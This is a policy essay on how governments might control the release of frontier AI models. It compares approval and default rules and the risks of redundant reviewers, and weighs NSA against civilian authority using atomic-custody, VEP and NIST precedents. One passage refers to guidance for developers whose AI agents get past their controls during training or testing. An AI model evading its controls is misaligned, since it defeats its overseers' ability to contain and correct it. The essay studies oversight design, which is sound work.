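Mistakes are only part of the problem, because a faction may also want the wrong result. Under a rule that requires k approvals out of n, the faction must control k bodies to force a release. To force a hold it needs n − k + 1, enough to leave the others one approval short. With three bodies, the numbers are:

- All must approve: three to force a release, one to force a hold.
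- A majority must approve: two for either.
- Any one may approve: one to force a release, three to force a hold.

The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so requiring one more approval makes a release harder to force and a hold easier to force by the same amount.

A faction that controls too few bodies to approve a model alone can still benefit from the other bodies' mistakes. If it controls one of three bodies under majority rule and wants a dangerous model released, it needs at least one of the two honest bodies to approve the model by mistake, which happens 36% of the time with the error rates above. If all three must approve, both honest bodies have to make that mistake, and the chance falls to 4%. But the faction could then block the release of any safe model.

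A strict release rule is worst at preventing exclusive use, in which a faction runs a model itself and keeps everyone else from having it. Among approval rules, requiring every body to approve a release best prevents a dangerous release but also makes exclusive use easiest. Suppose an agency already has a copy for testing, and no separate rule limits what it does with that copy. The agency can block the release by refusing its approval and keep using the model. It needs no allies except a developer willing or obliged to leave the copy in place.

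Releasing a model, holding it back and using it in government may each need a separate approval rule. A government could require two of three bodies to approve any operational use of an unreleased model, and all three to approve its release. A faction that controlled only one body could then block the release but not authorise the use, so it would need to control a second body to gain exclusive use of the model. This works only if someone can detect when an agency uses a model without approval.

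It also matters which bodies must agree. If two intelligence agencies and two civilian agencies share control of a model, and any two approvals are enough to release it, the intelligence agencies can release it by themselves. If the rule instead requires one approval from each pair, a faction still needs two agencies to force a release, but they must come from different parts of the government. However, the two agencies in either pair can then block a release together, whereas blocking one under the first rule takes three agencies. Neither rule offers much protection if a single superior can give orders to all four.

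### What happens when nobody decides

When reviewing bodies miss deadlines or disagree, a default rule determines what happens. Sah and Stiglitz compare rules that require approval with rules that allow a veto. If coordination costs nothing, a project is equally likely to go ahead whether it needs every reviewer's approval or proceeds unless a reviewer vetoes it.

Their result also depends on every reviewer answering. Suppose each of the three bodies has a 10% chance of missing the deadline, whatever it thinks of the model. If silence counts as refusal and all must approve, the bodies hold 46.9% of safe models and release 0.6% of dangerous ones. With the same rates of misjudgment, if silence counts as consent and any one body can block release by objecting, they hold 24.6% of safe models and release 2.2% of dangerous ones.

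The default also determines who gains by stalling. If a model is held until an official responds, the official can block it without ever issuing a refusal that the developer could appeal. If the model can be released once the deadline passes without a response, the developer can benefit by handing it over late or answering testers' questions slowly. A government can reduce stalling by developers by starting the review period only once testers have what they need, but then somebody has to decide when that is, and an agency that wants a delay can keep asking for more.

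Executive Order 14409 doesn't require approval, so under its terms a company can release a model if the government doesn't respond. Even so, OpenAI waited for the administration's reported agreement before launching GPT-5.6 publicly. The order's default is of limited use if companies are afraid to rely on it.

One compromise is to let any one of the three bodies stop a model for a week but require two to agree to extend the hold. With the original error rates and no missed deadlines, 27.1% of safe models would wait at least a week and 2.8% would wait longer. The initial hold would stop 99.2% of dangerous models, but 9.6% of all dangerous models would be released when it ended unless further testing persuaded a second body to extend it. This arrangement suits cases where a model must be stopped quickly but a long hold needs better evidence.

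Delay also does harm, and how much depends partly on whether the bodies work at the same time or one after another. If each needs 30 days, three simultaneous reviews take 30 days and three successive ones take up to 90. Successive review saves some work, because a model that fails early never reaches the later bodies. But with the error rates above, a safe model still goes through 2.71 reviews on average instead of three. Even that saving may help an office as small as CAISI, but tripling the wait is a large drawback.

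Sah and Stiglitz point out that waiting makes benefits worth less and may let competitors get there first. With frontier models, defenders also lose time they could have used to find and fix flaws in their own systems. A slow approval rule is even more dangerous when the bodies are deciding whether to withdraw a model already on sale, because the harm can continue until enough of them agree.

### When extra safeguards reduce safety

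Adding more reviewers does not necessarily make up for unreliable ones, as the political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). The article, about calls for more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001, describes three ways an added safeguard can make a system less safe.

Sagan describes a common-mode error, a single fault that defeats all the safeguards together. He explains it with aircraft engines in a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. A spare engine can keep a plane flying when another fails, but it can also catch fire and destroy the others. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures are this destructive. If each engine also had a 1% chance of failing on a flight (an invented figure), the chance of losing the plane would be 1% with one engine, 0.8% with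 two and 1.2% with three. According to Sagan, Boeing made a similar calculation when it chose two engines for the 777.

Each additional reviewing body that holds a model's weights may catch a dangerous model, but it may also leak the weights. If every body must approve a release, and each independently approves a dangerous model 20% of the time, a dangerous model gets out 4% of the time with two bodies and 0.8% of the time with three. But adding the third body makes the public less safe if its chance of leaking the weights is more than about 3%. A fourth body would have to keep its chance of a leak below about 0.6%. A government can therefore add auditors who see only test results more freely than it can add reviewers who hold the weights.

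Sagan's next mechanism is social shirking, where people make less effort because they expect others to do the job. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that this explains why more than 100 reviewers of NASA's Genesis spacecraft missed switches that were apparently installed upside down. That is possible, but reviewers who all trusted the same drawings could have missed the switches without shirking.

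Reviewers can also be less strict for reasons other than laziness. When Sah and Stiglitz let reviewers choose their own standards, those in a hierarchy set a lower bar than those in a polyarchy, because each knows that somebody else also checks the project. This can be sensible, since a chain of very strict reviewers rejects too many good projects, but it means that a hierarchy won't necessarily stop more bad ones than a polyarchy.

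In the worked example, shirking has to be severe before it cancels the benefit of requiring all three approvals. Each body would have to clear 58% of dangerous models, up from 20%, before the three together did as badly as one careful reviewer. A majority rule loses its advantage over that reviewer much sooner, once each body clears 29%.

The last mechanism is overconfidence, in which people take more risks because they trust the safeguards. Sagan calls this overcompensation. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Engineers worried that cold weather would stop a rubber seal in the booster rocket from working. Managers who had supported a delay changed their minds when an official reminded them of the backup seal, but the cold had weakened both. Other accounts blame pressure to launch or NASA's habit of accepting known faults, and either could also have contributed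 if Sagan is right. A developer might similarly cut its own testing because three government bodies will check the model later.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested the three mechanisms in a computer simulation where managers respond to every security gap by hiring guards. Only common-mode error, here infiltrators among the guards, made security fall as the force grew. Shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse. Overconfidence left the system more exposed to infiltrators but did not cause a decline by itself. The simulation holds the managers' capacity to supervise guards constant, and Ghaffarzadegan concludes that this capacity has to grow with the force.

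In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, Bunn (2004) accepts the warning but denies that it counts against adding guards in general. In one of Sagan's models, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards are useless. Bunn changes only the size of the reduction, to 15% of each guard's current effectiveness, and six guards together are then about 91% effective. No public data showed which version was closer to the truth.

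Bunn also explains how extra people can help. A larger force can require two people to be present wherever one traitor could cause a disaster, as is routine in handling nuclear weapons. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers is a serious threat, but one among twenty probably isn't. He suggests using mock attacks to measure how well guards perform. Testers of AI models could similarly give several bodies the same model with a known dangerous capability and record how often each body misses it and how often they miss it together.

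More than a decade later, at a Stanford event recorded in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan said that the exchange had shown him and Bunn how little good empirical work existed on insider threats. His argument is therefore strongest when a new reviewer can cause the harm directly, when reviewers can rely on one another without anyone noticing, or when the people under review take bigger risks because they expect someone to catch them. A government can limit reliance among reviewers by making each body record its verdict before it sees the others'.

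Norman raises a problem that Sagan left out. The most dedicated people will bypass safeguards that get in the way of their work, for instance by propping open a locked door. An approval rule with too many steps can likewise lead officials and developers to agree on a release by telephone and fill in the forms afterwards.

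## Dividing authority between intelligence and civilian agencies

An approval rule gives little protection if all the bodies it names have the same interests. In Washington, the dispute over which bodies to name has mostly been about the NSA and the Commerce Department. A government can let an intelligence agency decide about frontier models while civilian agencies advise it, or the reverse. It can also put both on one board and send their disputes to a higher official. The United States has tried or proposed each arrangement, though its longest experience with them comes from atomic weapons, software flaws and encryption standards.

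### When the NSA decides

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides which models count as covered, but developers can still legally release them. The American AI Security Act would make release depend on the NSA's advice. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced the bill on 10 November 2026.

According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the bill would have the Commerce Department write regulations for covered models, in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. Before releasing a covered model, or deploying a substantially modified one, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for capabilities that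 could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy without them.

The NSA would test the model and, in effect, decide on it. Commerce would have influence at the start, because it would define which models are covered, and therefore how many the NSA reviews. Civilian agencies would have little to do after that. Neither MeriTalk nor New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* mentions a civilian agency that could overrule a recommendation, or a way for developers to appeal one they think is unreasonable.

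The rule on missed deadlines is the best part of the design. Leicht worried that officials could hold back a model by testing it slowly, but under this bill slow testing would end in release. The NSA could still delay release by recommending something that takes months, such as rebuilding the model's safeguards. If the NSA also decides when the developer has done enough, the 60-day limit applies only to its first answer.

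The bill also asks the NSA to make judgments beyond its main expertise in codes, networks and hacking. To find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, the agency would probably have to borrow experts from elsewhere in government, such as the Energy Department's laboratories.

Rep. Josh Gottheimer is the senior Democrat on the House intelligence subcommittee that oversees the NSA. In a statement from his office, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he complained that a purely voluntary scheme "lacks real teeth". His position gives him a better view of the NSA's abilities than most members of Congress have, and it may also have made the agency the obvious choice to him.

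A civilian agency could also conduct mandatory reviews. A Senate bill of December 2024, which never became law, would have created an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department. According to AGORA's summary of the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, the bill would have banned the deployment of risky models, so it was at least as strict as Gottheimer's.

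### When a civilian commission decides

Congress has put civilians in charge of a dangerous military technology before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the American atomic programme from the army to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the president appointed with the Senate's consent.

An earlier bill had stalled in the Senate because opponents thought it could let the military regain control. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that the bill proposed a civilian-run agency but let the president appoint military officers to its top two posts if he declared a security threat. The president alone could therefore have undone civilian control in an emergency, when it mattered most.

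The Act that passed, the U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), gave the armed forces influence within the commission but not the final decision. It required a serving officer to head the commission's division for military uses, and it had nine civilians appointed by the president advise on scientific and technical questions. A Military Liaison Committee could object to any action or inaction by the commission that it thought would harm the armed forces. If the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy agreed, he could take the objection to the president, whose decision was final.

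*Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, a White House paper from 1961, records that the commission was also to develop, produce and store the weapons in peacetime, although the president could order it to deliver them to the armed services. If the two sides disagreed and the president did nothing, the weapons stayed with the commission.

That default lasted only a few years. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog traces the steps by which it gave way:

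- In 1950 President Truman and the commission agreed to move the non-nuclear parts of some bombs to England, Guam and a few aircraft carriers. The nuclear cores stayed in the United States, and fast planes would bring them if necessary.
- In April 1951, during the Korean War, Truman authorised the transfer of a small number of complete weapons to the military for use from Guam. He did not consult the commission first.
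- By September 1952 he had agreed that the Defense Department would hold all the bombs kept abroad and any that it needed at home. The commission would hold the rest.

In the Department of Defense's *Transfer of Custody of Atomic Weapons*, the acting Secretary of Defense made the practical argument that the armed forces needed to hold all completed weapons to be ready to fight. He objected to two organisations sharing responsibility for storing, maintaining and guarding the stockpile. Bombers that have to collect their weapons from another agency will take off later, and in a nuclear war might not take off at all.

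On 1 July 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission and the Department of Defense put into effect an agreed procedure for emergencies. Certain senior commanders, including the head of Strategic Air Command, could declare a defence emergency and take custody of nuclear weapons. The president and the commission's chairman would immediately receive a report that the transfer had begun. The military would return the weapons promptly once the emergency was over, but the same commanders, or someone above them, decided when that was, so the commission that was supposed to hold the weapons had no say in when the emergency began or ended.

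From Eisenhower's presidency onward, the military held nearly every American nuclear weapon, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Presidents transferred the weapons under a power the Act had given them from the beginning, not because Congress had changed its mind. When Congress rewrote the Act in 1954, it left the provisions on manufacture and custody much as they were.

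Civilians kept some control after the bombs left the commission's custody. The armed forces still could not use a weapon without the president's direct or delegated authority, and the Energy Department, which inherited the commission's weapons work, still designs and builds the warheads. But custody matters even without the right to use a weapon. *Guarding the guardians* counts where to deploy a weapon and how ready to keep it as operational decisions, and the commission had little influence over those once the bombs had gone.

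A civilian office that guarded frontier models would face the same pressure and would find custody harder to defend. When the commission handed over a bomb, it had one fewer, and anyone with access to the records could count the rest. A developer or testing office that gives the NSA a copy of a model still has the original, so the transfer seems to involve no loss. Getting the model back is also harder. The 1956 agreement required the military to return weapons, but an agency returns a model by deleting it, and outsiders can't easily confirm that it has deleted every copy.

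The Act left transfers to the president, so civilian control depended on whether he wanted it. The Act could have restricted transfers, for example by requiring the commission's consent or setting an expiry date for each one.

### When a mixed board decides

The US government has some experience of making intelligence and civilian agencies decide together. When one of its agencies discovers a zero-day (a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about) in a widely used program, it can either tell the maker, who can fix it for everyone, or keep the flaw secret and use it for hacking. Since 2010, a board of agencies has been supposed to make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). In Washington, "equities" means the interests each agency has at stake.

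The board's members include the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command, which all use flaws for spying or attack, and the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy and State, which have other interests. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* sets out the steps:

1. The agency that found the flaw sends a description to the board's secretariat and recommends disclosing it or keeping it.
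2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies. They have five days to say how either choice would affect their work.
3. If the agencies can't agree, the board votes.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to disclose it.
5. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders every year. If the government learns that criminals or foreign governments are using the flaw, members have one business day to decide again.

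An agency that loses a vote can appeal to the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defence policy. The board can also choose a compromise, such as warning only a few organisations or limiting how agencies may use the flaw.

The revised charter of 2017 favours disclosing a software flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. But the flaw stays secret while the agencies argue, so delay helps any agency that wants to keep it secret. The agency that found the flaw also writes the description the others rely on. If it understates how many hospitals run the software, the rest of the board may not find out. Even an honest estimate is difficult, because software makers themselves struggle to judge the risk. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that this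 is because other companies build their code into medical devices, banking machines and many other products.

Agencies may withhold a flaw from the board if they bought it under a confidentiality agreement or received it from a foreign government on similar terms. They have to tell the other members how many flaws they withhold, but the public doesn't see the number. A seller who wants to offer the same flaw to other customers will insist on confidentiality, so the exemption covers flaws that several buyers may already hold. Those flaws are among the most dangerous to leave unfixed.

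The mixed board also existed on paper for years before it started working as intended. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 the NSA internally reviewed the flaws it held instead of bringing them to the National Security Council. The public knew nothing of the process until 2014, when officials revealed it while denying a report that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw. The government released the charter in 2016 in response to a lawsuit.

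Published figures exist only for the 2023 fiscal year. The government disclosed 39 flaws through the process that year, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Of these, 29 were new cases and ten were flaws the board had earlier decided to keep secret. The intelligence agencies do not collect figures on how many of the 39 the software makers fixed, although the law requires that number to be reported.

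Officials used to say that the process led to disclosure in more than 90% of cases. If that was true of new cases in 2023, the board disclosed 29 flaws and kept at most three. At that rate, the ten old flaws it also released that year would be more than three years' worth of kept flaws. The board may clear old cases in batches, may have had many more cases in earlier years, or may keep more flaws than officials have suggested. We can't tell which from the published numbers, because they leave out how many flaws the board kept.

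The ten reversals are still the best public evidence that the annual review changes decisions. Without the review, an agency would have little reason to reopen a decision that suited it. But outsiders don't know why the board changed its mind. If foreign hackers had found the same flaws, they had a chance to use them before the board reversed its decisions.

An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the figures, complained that the public cannot tell how often offensive agencies outvote defensive ones, or how many decisions come from appeals. This information would matter as much for a board for frontier models, because without it outsiders could not tell whether civilians were losing every contested vote or everybody agreed.

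Only the duty to report to Congress is set by statute, so a president can change the rest. Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher who used to work on strategy at CISA, told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the government reversing the default, so that it kept flaws secret unless someone gave a reason to disclose them.

### What frontier models do to the board's workload

AI has made this kind of case-by-case review much harder. Researchers at Google counted 5,045 public disclosures of software flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The government's board never reviews most of these flaws, but the counts give some idea of how quickly people can now find them. *After the Flood* (Daniel and Healey, 2026) argues that the coming flood of AI-found flaws requires changes to the process.

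A board that ruled on frontier models would have far fewer cases, since a handful of companies release perhaps a few dozen important models a year. It could manage five days for written views, a vote and an appeal. But one decision about a model can settle thousands of decisions about flaws, because an agency with early access to a model like Mythos Preview can search common software for flaws before the software's makers do. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process was built to review each flaw after an agency found it, and it gives the other members no vote on whether the agency should have the model.

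A company can face the same choice. ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* describes Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview, as an attempt to build a private-sector version of the process, though no public agency had a vote in it.

The government has since created Gold Eagle under Executive Order 14409. This clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI has a wider membership, and Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department manage it together. Companies can report flaws voluntarily, and the clearinghouse checks them, removes duplicates and passes them to software makers through a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* reports that Gold Eagle is preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, with AI sorting them.

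Gold Eagle exists to get flaws fixed, so it discloses them by default, whereas the older board decides whether to disclose each one. That should help defenders. But the NSA belongs to one of the three departments that manage the clearinghouse, so companies have to trust that nobody will use their reports for hacking before a fix is ready. A rule against such use and a log of who opened each report would be worth having.

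Disclosing a flaw can also be dangerous because attackers may exploit it quickly. Google's researchers found that attackers exploited a flaw in remote-access software, which an AI agent had discovered, within four days of its public disclosure. A civilian agency that always voted to publish immediately would sometimes make people less safe. Software makers need time to prepare a fix, and someone has to decide how much time to give them.

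### NIST's experience with the NSA

CAISI's parent agency has worked with the NSA for decades, mainly on encryption. That history is the best evidence of whether a civilian office can take an intelligence agency's advice and stay independent.

In 1984 President Reagan gave the NSA a leading role in protecting government computers, including many that held no classified information. Congress thought this gave a spy agency too much influence over civilian life. The Computer Security Act of 1987 made the National Bureau of Standards, soon renamed NIST, responsible for security standards for the government's unclassified systems and gave the NSA an advisory role.

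Two years later the agencies signed an agreement on how to work together. It created a working group of three people from each agency to review techniques for protecting sensitive information before NIST made them public. If the agencies could not settle a disagreement within 60 days, either could take it to the Secretaries of Commerce and Defense, who could refer it to the president. Neither agency would act on the matter until the disagreement was resolved.

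NIST still had the authority to issue standards, but the last provision let the NSA stop one by disagreeing and waiting. This default rule, which the agencies chose themselves, partly reversed Congress's choice of which agency would decide. In 1994 the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress on science, concluded that the agreement appeared to give the NSA much more authority than Congress had intended in the Act.

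A more damaging episode began with a standard that NIST published in 2006. Encryption needs random numbers that an eavesdropper can't predict, and the standard included a method of producing them called Dual_EC_DRBG. The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, whose points can be multiplied by whole numbers. At each step the computer holds a secret number s. It multiplies Q by s and outputs most of one coordinate of the result as its random number. It then multiplies P by s, and one coordinate of that result becomes the next secret number.

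The NSA supplied P and Q. If whoever chose them knew a number d for which P = dQ, that person could work out the point sQ from a single output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the few digits that the method leaves out. Multiplying by d would then give d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which reveals the next secret number and so all later outputs. This would be practically impossible without d.

At a conference in 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out that Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers in a NIST standard, could contain a back door. NIST kept the method in its standard. In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA had deliberately weakened the method. NIST then advised people to stop using it, and dropped it from the draft of a revised standard in April 2014.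 Nobody has publicly shown that the NSA had the secret number needed to use the back door, but a standards body should not have needed proof before removing a method with an obvious place for one.

NIST asked its outside advisory committee to review what had happened. The committee's July 2014 report, which drew on a panel of outside experts, recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and make its process more open. NIST could still ask the NSA for advice, but it had to be able to assess that advice and reject it when necessary.

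Civilian agencies can still benefit from the NSA's advice. In the 1970s the NSA advised on an earlier encryption standard designed by IBM. The finished design resisted a powerful attack that IBM and the NSA knew about but academics did not publish until around 1990. The NSA also persuaded IBM that a shorter key would be enough, which made the code easier to break by brute force. The agency contributed knowledge that outsiders lacked, but it also argued for a choice that suited its own work of breaking codes. For years outsiders could not tell which parts of the design to worry about.

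Openness was the most effective remedy. When NIST replaced that standard, it invited designs from around the world, published them and let researchers attack them for several years. Two Belgians designed the winner. The NSA gave its opinion along with everyone else, and NIST did not have to take it on trust because outside researchers had also tested the designs.

Testers of frontier models can't copy all of this. NIST can publish an encryption algorithm and invite anyone to try to break it, because a good algorithm stays secure even when everyone knows how it works. But a detailed test of whether a model can attack a power station may help someone attack one. CAISI would therefore have to rely more on the committee's other remedy, employing enough good people to notice when the advice is wrong.

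Some cooperation can still happen in public. In October 2026 CAISI, the NSA's AI security centre and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents get past their controls during training or testing. CAISI developed the document with the other two, and a consortium of outside organisations commented on it, according to ExecutiveGov. Anyone can read and criticise the practices, unlike the classified threshold for covered frontier models.

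### CAISI and its British counterpart

CAISI is in a poor position to reject the NSA's advice. Transformer calculates that the office has about $15 million for 2026, made up of a $10 million appropriation and part of a government loan spread over two years. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times that budget and more than three times the staff. Neither CAISI nor the British institute can order a developer to do anything.

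The difference in influence between Britain's AISI and America's CAISI may matter more than the difference in funding. Transformer found that AISI contributes to British regulation and works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025, AISI appointed GCHQ's former chief AI officer as its interim director. In the United States, no one in the federal government or at the developers was legally required to listen to CAISI.

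Developers' documents suggest that AISI's work was also more useful to them than CAISI's. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This evidence is limited because companies choose what to include and CAISI may have done its most important work in secret. AISI's bigger budget would also explain part of the gap.

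AISI shows that a civilian body can have close intelligence ties and keep publishing. Its December report on the GPT-6 models disclosed its own configuration error. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director stopped CAISI from publishing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting based on anonymous sources. In these accounts, the pressure on CAISI came from the White House, and the NSA had no part in it.

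But Britain's arrangement has not faced a hard test. The leading developers are American, so British officials have much less power than American officials to stop a release, and less reason to fight over who decides. An institute led by someone from GCHQ might behave differently if GCHQ wanted to keep a model for itself and the institute wanted to warn everyone, but nothing on the public record shows what would happen.

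The American office was once meant to work similarly. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) describe an October 2024 presidential memorandum that made CAISI's predecessor a hub for evaluating national security threats. The office could do classified work while coordinating with the security agencies. They thought Britain might already be further along with such tests. The June 2026 order has the intelligence agency bring in civilians, instead of having the civilian office obtain the classified information it needs.

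Congress has never formally authorised CAISI, so a president can easily shrink or redirect it. A bipartisan draft bill would write the office into law and authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A smaller bill would raise the office's funding only to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. Transformer also reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving the office to the Energy, State or Defense Department.

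One reason to move it out of the Commerce Department is that the department exists to promote business. Its officials may be reluctant to hold back a product that an important American company wants to sell, just as the NSA may be reluctant to give up a tool. Civilian control therefore removes one conflict of interest but can introduce another. The Energy Department is a serious alternative because it has supercomputers, secure sites and long experience testing weapons that it does not use itself, though its laboratories also work for the military and have agreements with AI companies.

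### What intelligence agencies are good for

One argument for giving intelligence agencies a large role is that they know what foreign hackers can already do. A tester can measure whether a model breaks into a network, but needs that knowledge to judge how much the model adds to the danger. The NSA collects this information, and it also has secure buildings and computers, and staff who have broken into well-defended systems themselves. These staff are more likely than an academic to notice when a model's half-finished attack needs only a small correction.

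Zelikow and colleagues add that the people who study a threat are usually best at working out how to counter it. They compare this to vaccine research, where scientists must handle and sometimes create dangerous pathogens under strict safeguards. If they are right, keeping the NSA away from dangerous models would also weaken the country's defences.

The same skills give the agency a reason to keep secret the flaws it finds. The NSA has long used the phrase "nobody but us" for flaws that it believes only the United States can exploit and can therefore safely leave unfixed. That belief can be wrong. The agency kept one serious flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years, until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained its tool for exploiting the flaw. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017, and the group published the tool in April. Many organisations had still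 not installed the fix in May, when the WannaCry attack used the tool to lock computers around the world, including those of British hospitals.

Frontier models make it riskier for an agency to assume that "nobody but us" can find a software flaw. If one developer's model can find a flaw, a rival's model will probably find it within months, and the Chinese developers of open-weight models are not far behind. An agency that holds back a model to keep its advantage may keep it only briefly, while the makers of the affected software lose months they could have spent on repairs.

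The conflict doesn't always push the NSA toward secrecy, because the agency also has networks to defend. Daniel recalls that its hackers wanted some flaws disclosed because they were so dangerous. An agency that had just watched Mythos break into classified systems would have good reason to want the flaws fixed. But the director has to weigh both missions in private, so an outsider who sees a model held back can't tell which mission was the reason.

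These advantages justify giving the NSA access to models for testing and a strong voice in the result, but not the power to decide on release. That decision also depends on how much hospitals, banks and software makers would gain from the model, and the NSA has no special knowledge of that. Zelikow and colleagues similarly argue that evaluators in general should inform the balance between risk and benefit but leave democratic government to strike it.

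The arrangement with the most support in this record has a civilian office decide after the NSA and the office's own staff have each tested the model. The NSA would give written advice by a fixed date. If it disagreed with the decision, it could appeal to a named official within a few days, and the civilian decision would stand if nobody ruled on the appeal in time. This default avoids the problem with the 1989 agreement, but it is also the riskiest part of the arrangement because a dangerous model could be released while the official was still reviewing the appeal. The arrangement would therefore also need a separate, short emergency hold.

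The civilian office would need enough cleared staff and secure computing to repeat some of the NSA's tests. It should at least choose which tests to repeat, since the NSA could leave out awkward cases if it made the selection. CAISI probably could not do this checking for every important model within 30 days on a budget of $15 million a year. Until it can, it would mostly be approving the NSA's conclusions, even if a law named it as the decision-maker.

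## Secrecy and who is allowed to see the evidence

Even with more money and staff, a civilian office could disagree with the NSA only if its reviewers saw what the NSA saw. The executive branch decides who may see classified tests.

### How classification works

Presidents have written more of the American rules on secrecy than Congress has. Under an executive order that President Obama signed in 2009, the president, the vice president, the heads of certain agencies and officials they name in writing may classify information. They must be able to describe how disclosing the information would damage national security. The classification level rises with the expected damage, from Confidential to Secret to Top Secret. Anyone who summarises classified material must keep its classification, so a summary of a secret test is normally secret too.

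The government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. It can classify the NSA's tests of a model, but a developer's own tests of that model don't become classified just because the results are alarming.

To read classified material, a person needs both a clearance and a need to know. The government grants a clearance after a background investigation, and the person signs a promise not to disclose secrets. A need to know means that the person requires particular information to carry out a government function, and the officials who hold the information usually decide this separately. A trustworthy hospital security chief who wants to find out whether the NSA set its threshold sensibly still has no need to know in this sense. Members of Congress don't need clearances, but they still depend heavily on what agencies choose to show them.

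Outsiders who cannot see the evidence can check that the right official signed a decision on time, but not whether the test was sound or whether an older model would have done just as well. The June dispute over Fable 5 was about that last question, and outsiders could not tell who was right.

### Why secrecy tends to grow

Leicht argues that secrecy reinforces itself because an agency can explain its special insight only to people with a clearance, in a SCIF (a room built for handling secrets). Critics have to guess, so they make mistakes, and the agency can truthfully say that they have missed something. New work then goes to the agency, which produces more secret findings, even if everyone involved acts in good faith.

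The effect should be weaker for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, because companies produce much of the evidence. Anthropic publicly described what Mythos Preview could do, and Britain's AISI published its tests of the GPT-6 models. But this difference will last only while developers and foreign institutes keep testing the best models and remain free to publish the results.

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes a further difficulty in her book *The Double Black Box* (2025). National security agencies are one black box because they work out of public view. AI systems whose reasoning people can't easily follow are a second box inside the first. When an agency uses such a system, the public can't see what the agency is doing, and the agency's own officials may not fully understand why the system produced a particular answer. Deeks worries that this makes it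 harder to tell whether agencies are acting lawfully and competently, and to hold them to account. A security clearance can let an inspector see what an agency is doing, but it doesn't make the AI system's reasoning any easier to follow.

Her argument applies most directly to agencies that use AI, for example to choose whom to watch. A test of a model is easier to check because someone else can rerun it. But even skilled testers make mistakes, and readers know about AISI's misconfigured router only because AISI published the error. If the NSA made the same mistake in a classified test, few people outside the agency could notice.

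### The unpublished framework

The June order made the tests and the threshold secret but did not classify the voluntary framework for early access, and many observers expected to read it. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time but would not reveal its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. An official told Axios that the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that officials went through the text with selected companies, which agreed to the arrangement.

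Outsiders know the contents only through anonymous people briefed on White House meetings. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that is suing for the document, collects these reports. They describe a framework that covers closed models whose advanced capabilities could threaten national security, and excludes open models. It doesn't clearly define which capabilities are advanced or what counts as a threat. According to the reports, officials from several parts of the administration conduct the thirty-day review, during which the model is kept in a high-security environment with a log of who uses it. The developer's own employees face restrictions on access, so many of the people who built the model might be unable to use it during the review.

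In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for Lawfare, Adam Conner (2026) reports that in October the public still did not know which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal to Britain, because AISI can warn people about an American model only if the developer lets AISI test it.

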